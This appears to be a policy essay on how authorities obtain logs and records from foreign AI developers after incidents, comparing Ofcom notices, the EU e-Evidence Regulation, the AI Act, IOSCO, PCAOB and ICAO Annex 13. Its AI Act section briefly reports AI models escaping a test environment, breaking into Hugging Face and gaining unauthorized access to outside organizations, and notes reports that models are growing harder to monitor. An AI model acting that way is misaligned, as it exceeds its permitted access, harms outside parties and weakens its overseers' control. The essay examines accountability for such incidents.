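Personal liability works only on people the authorities can reach. Under the Online Safety Act, a company that fails to comply with an information notice can commit a crime, but the penalty is a fine. Prison is possible for lying to Ofcom, destroying the information, or deliberately encrypting it so that Ofcom cannot read it. Ofcom can also require a company to name a senior manager responsible for the answer, though its June 2025 notice to 4chan did not. The law firm Katten's *A Byrne storm is brewing* suggests that criminal sanctions give Ofcom more reach abroad, particularly through mutual legal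 assistance. That seems optimistic for a simple refusal to answer, because ignoring a British regulator's information notice is not a crime in the United States.

### Stopping a service and getting evidence

In October 2025 Ofcom closed its cases against four file-sharing services because they had blocked visitors from Britain (MLex, 2025). It kept such sites on a watchlist (Ofcom, 2025). This is a reasonable result for a regulator that wants to protect British users, but it would be a bad one for an investigator who needed to know what had happened on those services the month before.

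A pornography provider's case shows the same difference. In September 2026 Ofcom (2026) fined it £700,000 for having no age checks and £30,000 for ignoring an information request. The site introduced the checks, which protect children even if the company never answers Ofcom's questions.

Suppose an AI agent disconnects half a city's electricity, and the foreign developer refuses to hand over its change records. Blocking the service the next day would prevent a repeat, but the developer, having lost its local customers, would have less reason to cooperate, and its ordinary logs would keep expiring. The regulator would do better to order the developer to preserve its records first, and to restrict the service only as far as safety requires. It could then let the developer return to the market only once it had produced the records and fixed the fault. South Korea's experience with DeepSeek suggests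 that this can work on a company that wants to come back.

A company can defeat this approach by leaving the market instead of answering. It may do so if the records are damaging enough, because losing one medium-sized market could harm it less than handing over proof that managers ignored a warning. A Chinese developer may also need its government's approval to release data stored in China, even if it wants to comply.

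Open-weight models are much harder to block, but they can make some of the evidence easier to get. If the electricity company ran R1 on its own servers, the prompts and the agent's tool calls would never reach DeepSeek. The company would hold them, along with the exact version of the model, and the regulator could order it to produce them. The regulator could also rerun the incident on the same weights without anyone's permission, which it could not do with a closed American model. Only the training data and DeepSeek's own test results would still be in Hangzhou.

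## European Union law: a local representative who must answer

Ofcom and Italy's Garante were writing to companies that had nobody in Britain or Italy who could be held responsible for answering. Two EU laws deal with this problem by requiring a foreign company to appoint a local representative, a person or firm inside the Union who must receive official orders. Criminal investigators can use the e-Evidence Regulation, which began to apply on August 18, 2026. The European Commission's AI Office, a regulator, can use the AI Act, and its enforcement powers took effect on August 2 of that year.

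### A production order from Lyon to Dublin

The European Union's e-Evidence Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1543* (2023), lets an authority in one member state send an order to a provider's representative in another, wherever the provider stores the data. Clifford Chance's *EU e-Evidence Regulation and Directive* (2026) advises that parent companies outside the EU are covered if they have many users in the EU or target its markets, even if they have no European subsidiary or server.

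Suppose the man who used an American company's AI agent to empty pensioners' bank accounts lives in Lyon, and the company's representative is in Dublin. If the regulation covers the company, the order takes this path:

1. A French investigating judge decides that the order is necessary and proportionate. For conversations, the crime must carry a maximum sentence of at least three years or be on a list that includes hacking and payment fraud.
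2. The judge sends the representative a standard certificate that identifies the account, the data and the period. The judge's full reasons stay in France, which leaves the company little to challenge.
3. The company must preserve the data as soon as the certificate arrives and deliver it within ten days.
4. If it doesn't, the judge can ask the Irish authorities to enforce the order. They have five working days to decide whether to recognize it.

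For most orders seeking content, the judge must also notify the Irish authorities, who have ten days to object. They might object because the data is legally privileged or, for some offenses, because the conduct is not a crime in Ireland. The Lyon case needs no such notice because the crime took place in France and the suspect lives there, so no official outside France would review the order before the logs arrived.

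In an emergency, the company has eight hours to respond. An emergency requires an imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or to critical infrastructure whose failure would endanger people.

Fines can reach 2% of the company's worldwide turnover, and the company and its representative are both liable for them (Salgado, Propp and Giacometti, 2026, *The EU's E-Evidence Legal Framework*). A companion directive requires the company to give the representative the powers and resources it needs to comply. Unlike a local sales office, a representative in Dublin can't use a lack of access to logs in San Francisco as an excuse.

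A prosecutor can stop the logs from being deleted by issuing a European Preservation Order, which doesn't need a judge's approval. The order is available for any crime and lasts 60 days, which can be extended by 30. Once the prosecutor confirms that a request for the data has been sent, the company must keep the data for as long as the request takes, even if it goes through a treaty. But the regulation doesn't require companies to keep logs before they receive an order, so if a company deletes its logs after 30 days, an order that arrives on day 31 may be too late.

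### Whether the regulation covers a chatbot

The regulation covers email, messaging and telephone services, internet domain services, and any other online service that lets users communicate with each other. It also covers services that store or process data for users, but only if storage is "a defining component" of the service.

A chatbot's user normally communicates only with the company, which the law's preamble treats as a reason to exclude a service. Processing is easy to establish, because the preamble defines it as creating or altering data with computing power, but storage is harder. Storage is an obvious part of the appeal of a chatbot that keeps years of conversations and uploaded files, but not of an API that returns an answer and keeps nothing for the customer, even if the developer holds a copy for 30 days to check for abuse. Grok may be easier to classify than most chatbots,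 since X lets users talk to each other.

Salgado and colleagues note that no authority tells a company in advance whether the law covers it. A developer may find out only when an order arrives, and can then argue before the enforcing authority that the law does not cover its service.

An order must identify a user or account unless its purpose is to find out who the user is. Like a British order, it therefore cannot reach every session in which an agent made the same mistake. Safety flags seem to count as traffic data, which the regulation defines to include information that a provider's systems generate to give context about a service. Model change records and staff discussions fit the regulation poorly because they do not belong to any user.

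If a business uses the model to serve its own customers, investigators must normally approach the business first. They can go straight to the developer if they cannot identify the business or if approaching it might harm the investigation.

The US–UK agreement forbids British orders that target American companies. The EU regulation has no such rule and expressly allows orders in proceedings over a crime for which a company could be liable. In France, causing a death through carelessness carries up to three years in prison, a long enough maximum sentence for a French judge to seek a dead user's conversations, even if the developer were the suspect.

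Authorities can still use the regulation only in criminal proceedings or to find convicted people who have fled, and its preamble limits orders to a specific offense that has already taken place. Engineers investigating an unexplained power failure cannot use it, nor can a regulator checking a developer's safety controls.

### When American law forbids disclosure

If the US Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, it forbids the American company from sending the Lyon conversations to France. Article 17 of the regulation gives the company ten days to object that complying would break such a law. It may not object merely because the data is in the United States, or because American law has no similar order. If the French judge insists, a French court must review the order. In the meantime, the company must preserve the data but need not hand it over.

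The court first asks whether the American law applies and prohibits disclosure. If it does, the court weighs much the same interests as an American judge applying comity. It gives most weight to what the American law protects and to how closely the case is connected with each country.

In the Lyon case, the suspect, the victims and the crime are all in France, so the court might well uphold the order. The company would then have to choose between a European fine of up to 2% of its turnover and the risk that the suspect sues it in the United States. Before August 2026, it could tell the judge to use the treaty instead, at little risk to itself. Under the regulation, that answer could lead to a fine, although an agreement that the EU and the United States are negotiating could remove the conflict. If the court sides with the company, the judge can have the data preserved while France sends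 a treaty request.

### A slow start

Many member states were not ready. On March 27, 2026, the Commission sent formal notices to 22 of them for not reporting that they had fully written the companion directive into national law, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The EU’s e-Evidence Framework Goes Live in August* (2026). Salgado and colleagues warned in June that judges might not know where to send an order if the company had no representative under national law. Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026) reported on August 18 that significant gaps remained in the Netherlands and many other countries.

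Since that day, member states have had to record how many orders they issue and how long companies take to produce the data. The Commission's first annual report is not due until June 2028. It should show whether companies meet the ten-day deadline. The published accounts of the US–UK agreement do not give that information for the British deadline.

### What the AI Act requires after an incident

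The AI Act applies whether or not a crime has occurred. It regulates general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, and adds duties for those with systemic risk. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The provider of such a model (the company that develops it and puts it on the market) must test it, assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists cyberattacks and loss of control among these risks.

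Sidhu and colleagues quote the Act's definition of a serious incident. It is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

They point out that the definition is based mainly on harm that has occurred and leaves out near misses. If police arrest a man before he uses a bomb recipe from a chatbot, the developer probably has nothing to report.

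Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", but it doesn't specify a number of days. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, sets deadlines in days. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show that it meets the Act's requirements in some other way. Article 73 sets similar deadlines for providers of high-risk AI systems, such as systems that help run a power grid.

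| Harm | Code of Practice, for models with systemic risk | Article 73, for high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days | No separate deadline |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm | 15 days | 15 days |

Under the Code, the developer must give notice of the incident and eventually explain its root cause, including the outputs that led to the harm, the inputs behind them and any safeguard that failed. It must update the AI Office at least every four weeks, send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, and keep the records for five years. An investigator would want nearly all of this. But the developer writes the report itself, and the deadlines begin only when it learns that its model was involved.

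### The AI Act's representative

Under Article 54, a provider outside the EU must appoint an authorized representative in the EU before it puts a general-purpose model on the market there. The representative keeps the model's technical documentation for ten years and must give the AI Office information when the Office makes a reasoned request. The Office may write to the representative instead of the company.

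This representative is weaker than its e-Evidence counterpart, because the Act's fines for general-purpose models apply only to the provider. It must also resign and tell the AI Office why if it has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act. Its explanation could be a valuable warning, but the Office would lose its local contact when it most needed one.

### Which logs the Commission can demand

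Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documents a provider has drawn up under the Act, along with "any additional information that is necessary" to assess its compliance. Those documents include evaluation results and incident reports. The additional information could include change records, safety flags and reviewers' notes, if the Commission is assessing whether the company recognized a danger and reduced it.

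Article 91 doesn't mention raw conversations. A developer could argue that it doesn't cover them, because Article 21 expressly gives authorities access to the automatic logs of high-risk systems, which suggests that lawmakers named logs when they meant to include them. The Commission could answer that it cannot check a root cause analysis without the conversation it describes. For the conversations in one reported incident, the Commission has the better argument, because Article 91's phrase "any additional information" is broad. It would have more trouble justifying a demand for a million users' chats if a count of safety flags would be enough. The power is too new for a court to have settled this.

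Under Article 92, the Commission can also evaluate the model itself if the company's information is insufficient or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model through an API or to its source code, and it can appoint independent experts. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces the detailed rules, which have been in force since August 10, 2026. Investigators could use such access to rerun an incident if they get the same model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that a developer's unannounced updates can make an event impossible to reproduce, and that outsiders still have no good way to verify which version they are testing.

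Article 101 allows fines for companies that refuse information or access, or give misleading answers. The maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with $100 billion in turnover could be fined up to $3 billion, far more than 4chan's penalty for ignoring Ofcom.

The Commission cannot search a developer's offices under these provisions, and it has no equivalent of the European Preservation Order. If its request arrives after the ordinary logs have expired, it will have to rely on what the developer chose to save.

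### If the developer pleads American law

The AI Act has no procedure like Article 17 of the e-Evidence Regulation for a company facing conflicting legal obligations. An American developer could cite the Stored Communications Act to withhold users' conversations, but not its own internal records.

The conflict over conversations could be real, because CLOUD Act agreements cover only serious crime and so could not help the Commission. The company could ask the user or business customer for consent. If the company still refused to hand over the conversations, the Commission would have to decide whether to fine it, and the EU courts could cancel or reduce the fine. Article 101 requires intent or negligence, so a company that had produced everything else and explained the conflict would have a reasonable defense. That defense would be weaker for the conversations of European ChatGPT users, because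 their provider is OpenAI Ireland.

### The firm that deploys the model

If an electricity company's AI agent cuts power to half a city, the AI Office can ask the developer about the model. But the electricity company holds the instructions it gave the agent and the record of what the agent did, and a national authority would normally supervise the agent as a high-risk system.

The Act requires a firm that deploys a high-risk system to keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months. If the firm identifies a serious incident, it must immediately tell the system's provider and then the authorities. These duties could be more useful than anything in Article 91, since Dehghantanha and Homayoun write that people often first notice an incident at the deploying firm.

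These rules are not yet in effect. The 2026 amendments postponed them to December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028, for systems built into regulated products, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models started on time. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact for supervising AI systems, so some national authorities may not be ready to do their part of an investigation.

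### What the AI Office has asked for

The AI Office used its new powers within weeks of gaining them. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first requests to August 24 and says that providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. He is a lawyer whose firm acts as a representative for GPAI providers. The Office called each letter a "simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company can decline a simple request without being fined, but Article 101 of the AI Act makes no such exception.

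Two incidents that summer gave the Office a specific reason to ask. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then said that a Claude model had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations during testing. According to 高, Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post.

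Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites a Euronews story. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the later questions covered how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Treaty requests and executive agreements are not designed to answer such questions about causes and safeguards.

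Unlike 4chan, OpenAI and Anthropic both replied. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing their answers on December 6, and cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January. Neither company's answers are public, so outsiders can't tell whether they included original logs or only descriptions of them.

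The companies may have a good legal defense, because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could still treat the incidents as failures to assess risk. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, though neither company meant its agents to act outside the test environment. If the exemption applies, the Commission might have no right to the records of some of the most alarming incidents so far.

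### Cost, retaliation and withdrawal

A provider must have someone available at any hour to meet an eight-hour deadline, and must pay for its own connection to the EU's system for exchanging orders. That expense is hard to call excessive for a company that can afford to train a model with systemic risk. Small online services have a fairer complaint about it, which is why the Commission must offer a free web interface for receiving orders.

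The regulator's limited staff may be the bigger problem. Forty of the 140 people at the European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. In an open letter that Uuk describes, civil society groups and researchers warn that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to check those declarations. Forty people would struggle to do that for every leading developer.

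Trade retaliation is a more serious threat. In August 2025 President Donald Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American technology companies. A request for information about a hacking incident is easier to defend than a rule about political speech, and the Commission has kept sending requests. It has not yet fined an American AI developer under the Act, so its willingness to do so is untested.

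A developer could also leave the EU. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating there if it could not comply with the AI Act, but two days later he said it had no plans to leave. Leaving to avoid answering questions would be very costly, because the EU is a much larger market than Italy or South Korea. The Commission can also threaten to remove a model. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes its spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying in September that it could restrict, withdraw or recall a model "in extreme cases". Removing a model would hurt local businesses, as blocking would, so a fine for an incomplete answer is the more believable threat.

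## Channels built for regulators and accident investigators: securities records and aircraft crashes

The European Commission can fine an AI developer that withholds records, but no American agency has to help it collect them. Securities regulators and air accident investigators, by contrast, can ask their counterparts abroad for evidence even when they don't suspect a crime.

### How one securities regulator collects evidence for another

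Suppose the securities regulator in Ontario suspects that someone in Toronto spread false rumors about a mining company and traded its shares through a broker in New York. The regulator can write to the SEC, its American counterpart, to ask for the broker's records. The SEC uses its own powers to order the broker to produce them, then sends them to Toronto.

The two regulators would rely on the *Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding* (2002) of the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO). IOSCO's members regulate more than 95% of the world's securities markets, according to its *Annual Report 2024* (2024). A request under the memorandum must describe the facts, the rules that someone may have broken and how the information would help. It can cover the records needed to reconstruct a trade, the identity of the people behind an account or a company, and statements from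 witnesses. The regulator can ask for documents from anyone who may have them, not only brokers.

| | Treaty request to the United States | Request under the IOSCO memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Who asks | Usually prosecutors | Securities regulators |
| What they must be investigating | Usually a crime | A possible breach of securities rules |
| Whether the conduct must be unlawful in both countries | Yes for a search warrant; otherwise it depends on the treaty | No |
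| Who orders the evidence | Usually a judge | The other regulator, or another public body in its country |
| Whether the duty to help is legally binding | Yes, with exceptions | No |

A regulator may refuse if helping would break its own country's law, or if prosecutors there have already charged the same people over the same facts. It may also refuse on grounds of "public interest or essential national interest", a phrase about as vague as the wording in the treaties. A government that disliked an investigation could use that phrase much as the United States used its discretion against the French in the X case. But the refusing regulator has to give its reasons and consult the requesting regulator, whose help it will probably need before long.

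The Ontario regulator must keep the broker's records confidential, but it may use them in civil, administrative or criminal proceedings over the suspected manipulation. It would need the SEC's consent to use them for an unrelated purpose, such as helping a privacy commissioner. If a court orders it to disclose the records, it must warn the SEC and raise any available legal objections.

IOSCO reported in 2022 that the number of signatories had grown from eight in the first year to 129, and that regulators had made more than 5,500 requests in the previous year. These figures show that requests are routine, but not how many succeeded or how long the answers took.

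### The powers a regulator must have at home

The memorandum creates no legal obligations, so its value depends on what each signatory can do under its own law. If the Ontario regulator could not compel Canadian brokers to hand over records, the SEC would get little in return for its help.

IOSCO therefore checks a regulator's legal powers before letting it sign. The applicant fills in a questionnaire and attaches the laws that allow it, or another public body in its country, to compel records and statements. It must show that it can pass this material to a foreign authority even if it has no interest of its own in the case. It must also identify the laws that require firms to keep the records and state how long firms must keep them. A team from other regulators compares the answers with the laws.

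IOSCO does not accept every applicant as a full signatory. South Korea and Uruguay spent time on a list of members that had to make changes before IOSCO accepted them, according to A-Team Insight's *Six Further Jurisdictions to Join IOSCO’s Fight*. Markets Media's *Iosco Strengthens Cross-Border Cooperation* describes a resolution that put pressure on members that had not become full signatories by barring them from nominating leaders and suspending their votes and committee seats. A signatory that stops cooperating can face suspension, expulsion or public notice of its failure.

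The SEC can take part because in 1988 Congress gave it the power to investigate on behalf of a foreign securities authority, even when the conduct would not break American law. An American AI regulator would need a similar power before it could order OpenAI to produce change records for a regulator in Seoul.

The Federal Trade Commission has a comparable power under the US SAFE WEB Act of 2006, which lets it use its investigative powers to help foreign agencies pursue fraud, deception and practices similar to those it polices. If a developer had misled Korean customers about its safety testing, the Korean regulator might persuade the Commission to demand the evaluation results. The act would fit an unexplained power failure much less well, because the failure might not involve any deception. The act expires in September 2027 unless Congress renews it.

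Securities regulators can already use the IOSCO memorandum for some AI incidents. If an AI investment assistant steered clients in Toronto toward a fraudulent product, the Ontario regulator could ask the SEC to obtain the developer's internal notes about the incident. The clients' conversations with the assistant would be harder to get if the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, because the SEC is a civil agency and cannot obtain a search warrant.

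IOSCO ran into the same difficulty with older technology. In 2017 it approved an enhanced memorandum that covers audit papers, telephone and internet records, compelled interviews and help with freezing assets, according to *IOSCO EMMOU*, a page from Hong Kong's securities regulator, the SFC. But the internet records that regulators promise to get from service providers exclude the content of messages. Even with that exception, regulators have been slow to join. Three more signed in May 2025, bringing the total to 30, according to Mondo Visione's *Securities Commission Malaysia Signs IOSCO’s Enhanced Multilateral MOU* (2025).

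An AI version could make the same compromise by leaving out users' conversations and covering change records, evaluation results and staff discussions, which the Stored Communications Act generally does not protect. It would still need the United States to join. If Canada, South Korea and the EU signed without it, they could share incident reports they already held, where their confidentiality rules allowed it, but none could compel a company in San Francisco to produce records on another's behalf.

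Securities records are also easier to request. Every trade has an account, a time, a price and a quantity, and the law requires brokers to keep records of them. AI developers record different things in different formats, so a regulator might have to ask what records exist before it could request any. Nearly every country has brokers whose records other countries will someday want, but only a few have a leading AI developer, so most governments would have little evidence to offer the United States in exchange.

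### The dispute over Chinese audit papers

The United States was once in the position a foreign AI regulator would be in now, because it wanted records that were in China and the Chinese government would not release them.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the auditors of companies listed on American exchanges. Congress created it in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, and gave it power over foreign auditors too. Its inspectors read audit papers, the notes and evidence behind an auditor's opinion of a company's accounts. Chinese authorities treated these papers as potential state secrets. Since 2020, China's securities law has also barred foreign regulators from gathering evidence directly in China and barred firms from sending securities documents abroad without official approval.

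In a September 2025 speech, *Financial Statement Auditors*, PCAOB board member George Botic recalled that the PCAOB's access had remained "stymied" despite more than a decade of negotiations. By 2021, it had never completed a full inspection of an auditor based in mainland China, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB designates China and Hong Kong unavailable for audit investigations*.

Congress changed the terms in December 2020 with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. If a foreign government's position kept the PCAOB from inspecting that country's auditors completely for three consecutive years, the SEC had to ban trading in the companies they audited. The dispute then moved quickly:

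- **December 2021.** PCAOB (2021) formally found that it could not inspect auditors in mainland China and Hong Kong because of positions the Chinese authorities had taken.
- **April 2022.** China's securities regulator proposed dropping a rule that Chinese agencies should lead any on-site inspection.
- **August 2022.** The PCAOB signed a protocol with that regulator and the Chinese finance ministry. PCAOB's *China Agreement* (2022) called it the most detailed agreement it had ever reached with China.
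- **September 2022.** Inspectors arrived in Hong Kong. About 200 companies faced removal from American exchanges if the visit failed, according to Accounting Today's *Top PCAOB audit watchdog issues fresh warning on China inspections*.
- **December 2022.** PCAOB (2022) announced that it had obtained complete access for the first time and withdrew its earlier finding. Congress shortened the three years to two that month.

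The PCAOB chose the first two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong, without consulting the Chinese government. TMTPost reported that the inspectors saw complete papers, kept what they needed and questioned the auditors directly. China, however, said that documents would pass through its own regulators and that its officials would take part in the interviews, so each government could tell its public that it had kept control.

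The inspectors who reviewed the papers found serious deficiencies in all four of the KPMG Huazhen audits they examined and in three of the four PricewaterhouseCoopers audits. In November 2023 the PCAOB fined three China-based firms and four people a total of $7.9 million, according to its *All International Updates*.

The access had lasted four years by October 2026, when the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, made his first visit to mainland China and watched an inspection in Shanghai. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reports that the American side still regarded full access as the key to cooperation. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) adds that Washington was scrutinizing the agreement more closely. Some of the companies have also avoided the agreement by using auditors outside China. Botic counted about 70 share offerings in the United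 States by mainland Chinese companies in the first part of 2025, most of them with such auditors.

### What the threat of delisting changed

The threat worked because losing access to American investors would have hurt some of China's largest companies, which mattered to the Chinese government, and the government could prevent this by changing its position. Fining an auditor in Shanghai would have achieved little, because the auditor could not hand over its papers without official approval.

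A government that wanted logs from American AI developers could copy this design. It could announce that its public agencies would stop buying American AI services if US law or the Justice Department kept its regulator from obtaining records for two years. The developers would then have a reason to lobby Washington for an exception to the Stored Communications Act, instead of citing the act as a reason to refuse.

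Few governments could make such a threat credible. By Botic's figures, American stock markets account for nearly half of the value of all listed shares, so a Chinese company removed from New York could not easily find a comparable market. The EU's market for AI services may be large enough for it to make a similar threat, but Canada's and South Korea's probably are not. Delisting would have hurt American investors, but they had three years to sell their shares. A hospital that relies on one developer's model may have no replacement ready if that developer is barred from the market.

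A market threat also works too slowly for an incident. China signed the protocol 20 months after the American law passed. That delay was tolerable because American law requires auditors to keep their papers for seven years, but an ordinary API log would have expired about 19 months before the signing. The threat could secure a standing agreement for future cases, but the evidence in the case that prompted it would be lost unless the developer already had a duty to preserve its logs.

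### Who investigates an air crash

Air accident investigators rely on Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, maintains the annex. The current edition, *Annex 13* (2024), replaced the earlier ones in November 2024.

The country where an aircraft crashes must investigate, although it may delegate all or part of the work, according to Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*. It must also notify the other countries connected to the aircraft. Each may send an accredited representative, an official who takes part in the investigation and can bring advisers. The table shows how these rules applied to Air India flight 171, which crashed in Ahmedabad in June 2025.

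| Country's role in Annex 13 | Air India 171 | Closest equivalent for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Where the accident happened | India, which leads the investigation | Where the harm happened, which may be many countries at once |
| Where the aircraft is registered | India | Usually none |
| Where the operator is based | India, home of Air India | Home of the business that deployed the agent |
| Where the aircraft was designed and built | United States, home of Boeing | Home of the developer |
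| Whose citizens died | United Kingdom, among others | Homes of the victims |

The rights of the country of design are the part most relevant to AI. Its representative may visit the scene and examine the wreckage, as UK AAIB's *The AAIB's role in aircraft accident and serious incident investigations overseas* explains, and may also see the other relevant evidence and comment on the draft report. In return, the country must promptly supply relevant information about the aircraft, according to IFALPA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a glance*, a summary by the international pilots' federation.

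Boeing's engineers normally attend as advisers to the American representative. Letting a manufacturer help investigate its own aircraft creates an obvious conflict of interest, but investigators need people who understand the design, and the manufacturer needs to learn quickly whether its other aircraft have the same fault. In an AI investigation, the investigators and the developer would have the same needs.

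If a similar rule had covered the Tumbler Ridge shooting, the United States would have had to supply relevant information about ChatGPT promptly and could have sent someone to work with the Canadian investigators. The chief coroner would not have depended entirely on what OpenAI volunteered. But the United States accepts this duty for aircraft partly because it wants its investigators present whenever a Boeing crashes abroad. It would gain less from an equivalent rule for AI, because an American developer can usually learn what went wrong from its own logs.

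Annex 13 also assumes that an accident happens in one place. A faulty model update could cause small failures in 30 countries on the same day, and each country could claim the right to lead the investigation.

### The recordings from Air India 171

Flight 171, a Boeing 787 bound for London Gatwick, crashed shortly after takeoff on June 12, 2025, killing 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground. The aircraft carried two recorders, each storing flight data and cockpit sound. India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau recovered both from the crash site within four days. AIN's *Aviation Heeds Lessons from ICAO Annex 13* (2023) notes that investigators should read recorders without delay. The Indian bureau read one in Delhi later that month, using equipment from the US National Transportation Safety Board.

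In this case, the investigators got the records with little trouble, and the dispute was about who else could have them. In its preliminary report in July 2025, the bureau disclosed that both engines' fuel switches had moved to the cutoff position within about a second of each other. It also said that one pilot had asked the other why he cut off the fuel, and that the other had denied doing so. It did not identify the speakers or publish the full exchange.

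Within months, petitioners asked India's Supreme Court for the recorder data and an independent investigation. Yadav's *Air India crash report likely in Oct* reports that the bureau filed an affidavit in July 2026 opposing both requests, arguing that Indian law and the aviation treaty gave it exclusive authority to investigate. Families of the dead then demanded the raw data. In The Pioneer's *AI-171 crash victims’ kin seek black box data* (2026), Romin Vahora, who lost three relatives, asked why the bureau had released part of the cockpit conversation if such material had to stay private. He suspected an attempt to shift blame onto the pilots.

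Annex 13 gives the bureau good grounds for refusing. It bars investigating countries from releasing cockpit recordings, witness statements and similar records for purposes other than accident investigation, unless a designated authority decides that the benefit of disclosure outweighs the harm to the current and future investigations. Pilots accept cockpit microphones on the understanding that outsiders will not hear the recordings. But Vahora's complaint is also reasonable. By releasing two lines of a conversation, the bureau invited the speculation about the pilots that confidentiality is supposed to prevent, and nobody outside the investigation could check whether the lines were representative.

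The delay made this worse. Under Annex 13, the final report was due within 12 months if possible, which would have been June 2026. In July the bureau expected a draft in October. On November 18 the Indian government told the Supreme Court that the report needed another two to three weeks (James, 2026, *Air India 171 final report due in 2-3 weeks, court told*). A US-based safety group had meanwhile accused the bureau of withholding maintenance records and flight data, and the bureau replied that its team was examining documents it had received through a British expert (Gajara, 2026, *US Aviation Safety Group Accuses AAIB Of Withholding Critical Data*).

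Final reports on international air accidents are often late, and half of investigations have none (Ryan, 2026, *Half of International Air Accident Probes Lack Final Reports*). ICAO cannot fine a government that never publishes one. An AI treaty modelled on this system could give investigators the evidence and still leave everyone else without a published explanation.

### Keeping cause apart from blame

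The only purpose of an investigation under Annex 13 is to prevent accidents. SKYbrary's *ICAO Laws and Regulations* (2022) quotes the annex's rule that the investigation is not meant "to apportion blame or liability". Police and courts can run their own cases, but these are supposed to be separate.

Separating safety investigations from prosecutions encourages people to talk, because a mechanic who skipped a check is more likely to admit it to someone who wants to fix the procedure than to someone who may prosecute him. American law supports this by keeping the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause of a crash out of lawsuits for damages, although lawyers can still use the underlying facts.

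AI developers' staff might be more candid under the same protection. An OpenAI reviewer could explain why nobody called the police about the Tumbler Ridge shooter without giving the families' lawyers an admission to use in court. But the protection would have to cover only what people tell the investigators. If it also covered the review notes and messages from June 2025, the company could keep its most damaging records out of court by giving them to an accident investigator first.

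The two questions would also be harder to keep apart. In aviation, the investigator usually works for a body that neither regulates airlines nor prosecutes them. The EU's AI Office receives incident reports, decides whether the developer broke the law and can recommend a fine to the Commission. A developer that answered the Office's questions frankly could be giving it evidence to use against the developer.

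### A flight recorder and a developer's log

The recorders were in the wreckage, so the Indian investigators did not have to ask Boeing for them. ICAO's standards specify which recorders airlines must carry and what the recorders must capture, and manufacturers build them to survive a crash. An AI developer decides much of what to log and keeps the logs on computers that the investigator may never see. The closest thing to a recorder at the scene is the copy held by the business that deployed the agent, but that copy usually lacks the developer's safety flags and change records.

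Flight recorders can lose evidence too. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 over Oregon, and investigators lost the cockpit audio because nobody switched off the recorder before it overwrote its two-hour recording. ICAO already required large new airliners to keep 25 hours of audio. A government could likewise require AI developers to keep logs for longer, but those logs are a very different kind of record from cockpit audio.

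A cockpit recorder captures a few professionals at work who know it is running. A developer's log may contain users' medical symptoms, marital problems or business plans, and an investigator who wants to know whether a fault was widespread may need thousands of such conversations from people unconnected to the accident. Those users have not agreed to anything like the bargain that pilots made. Letting foreign investigators copy the whole log, as they can copy a flight recorder, would therefore be much harder to defend than letting them search it on the developer's premises and take only the relevant exchanges.

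## One AI incident tested against every channel

The following incident is invented. On Monday, March 1, 2027, an AI agent that manages staff accounts for six hospitals in northern England mistakes a routine software change for a cyberattack and locks out the staff. For 19 hours, doctors cannot open the records of 140,000 patients. The hospitals divert ambulances and postpone operations, but nobody dies, and engineers find no sign of an intrusion or any other crime. The agent runs on a model from a developer in San Francisco, which updated the model on February 25.

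A British health regulator wants to know whether the agent could do the same thing elsewhere that week. It needs three kinds of record from the developer by March 31, when the ordinary logs of the incident will be 30 days old:

- action traces, to learn why the agent concluded that it was under attack
- safety flags, to learn whether the developer's filters noticed the mass lockout
- model change records, to learn whether the February update made the agent quicker to act

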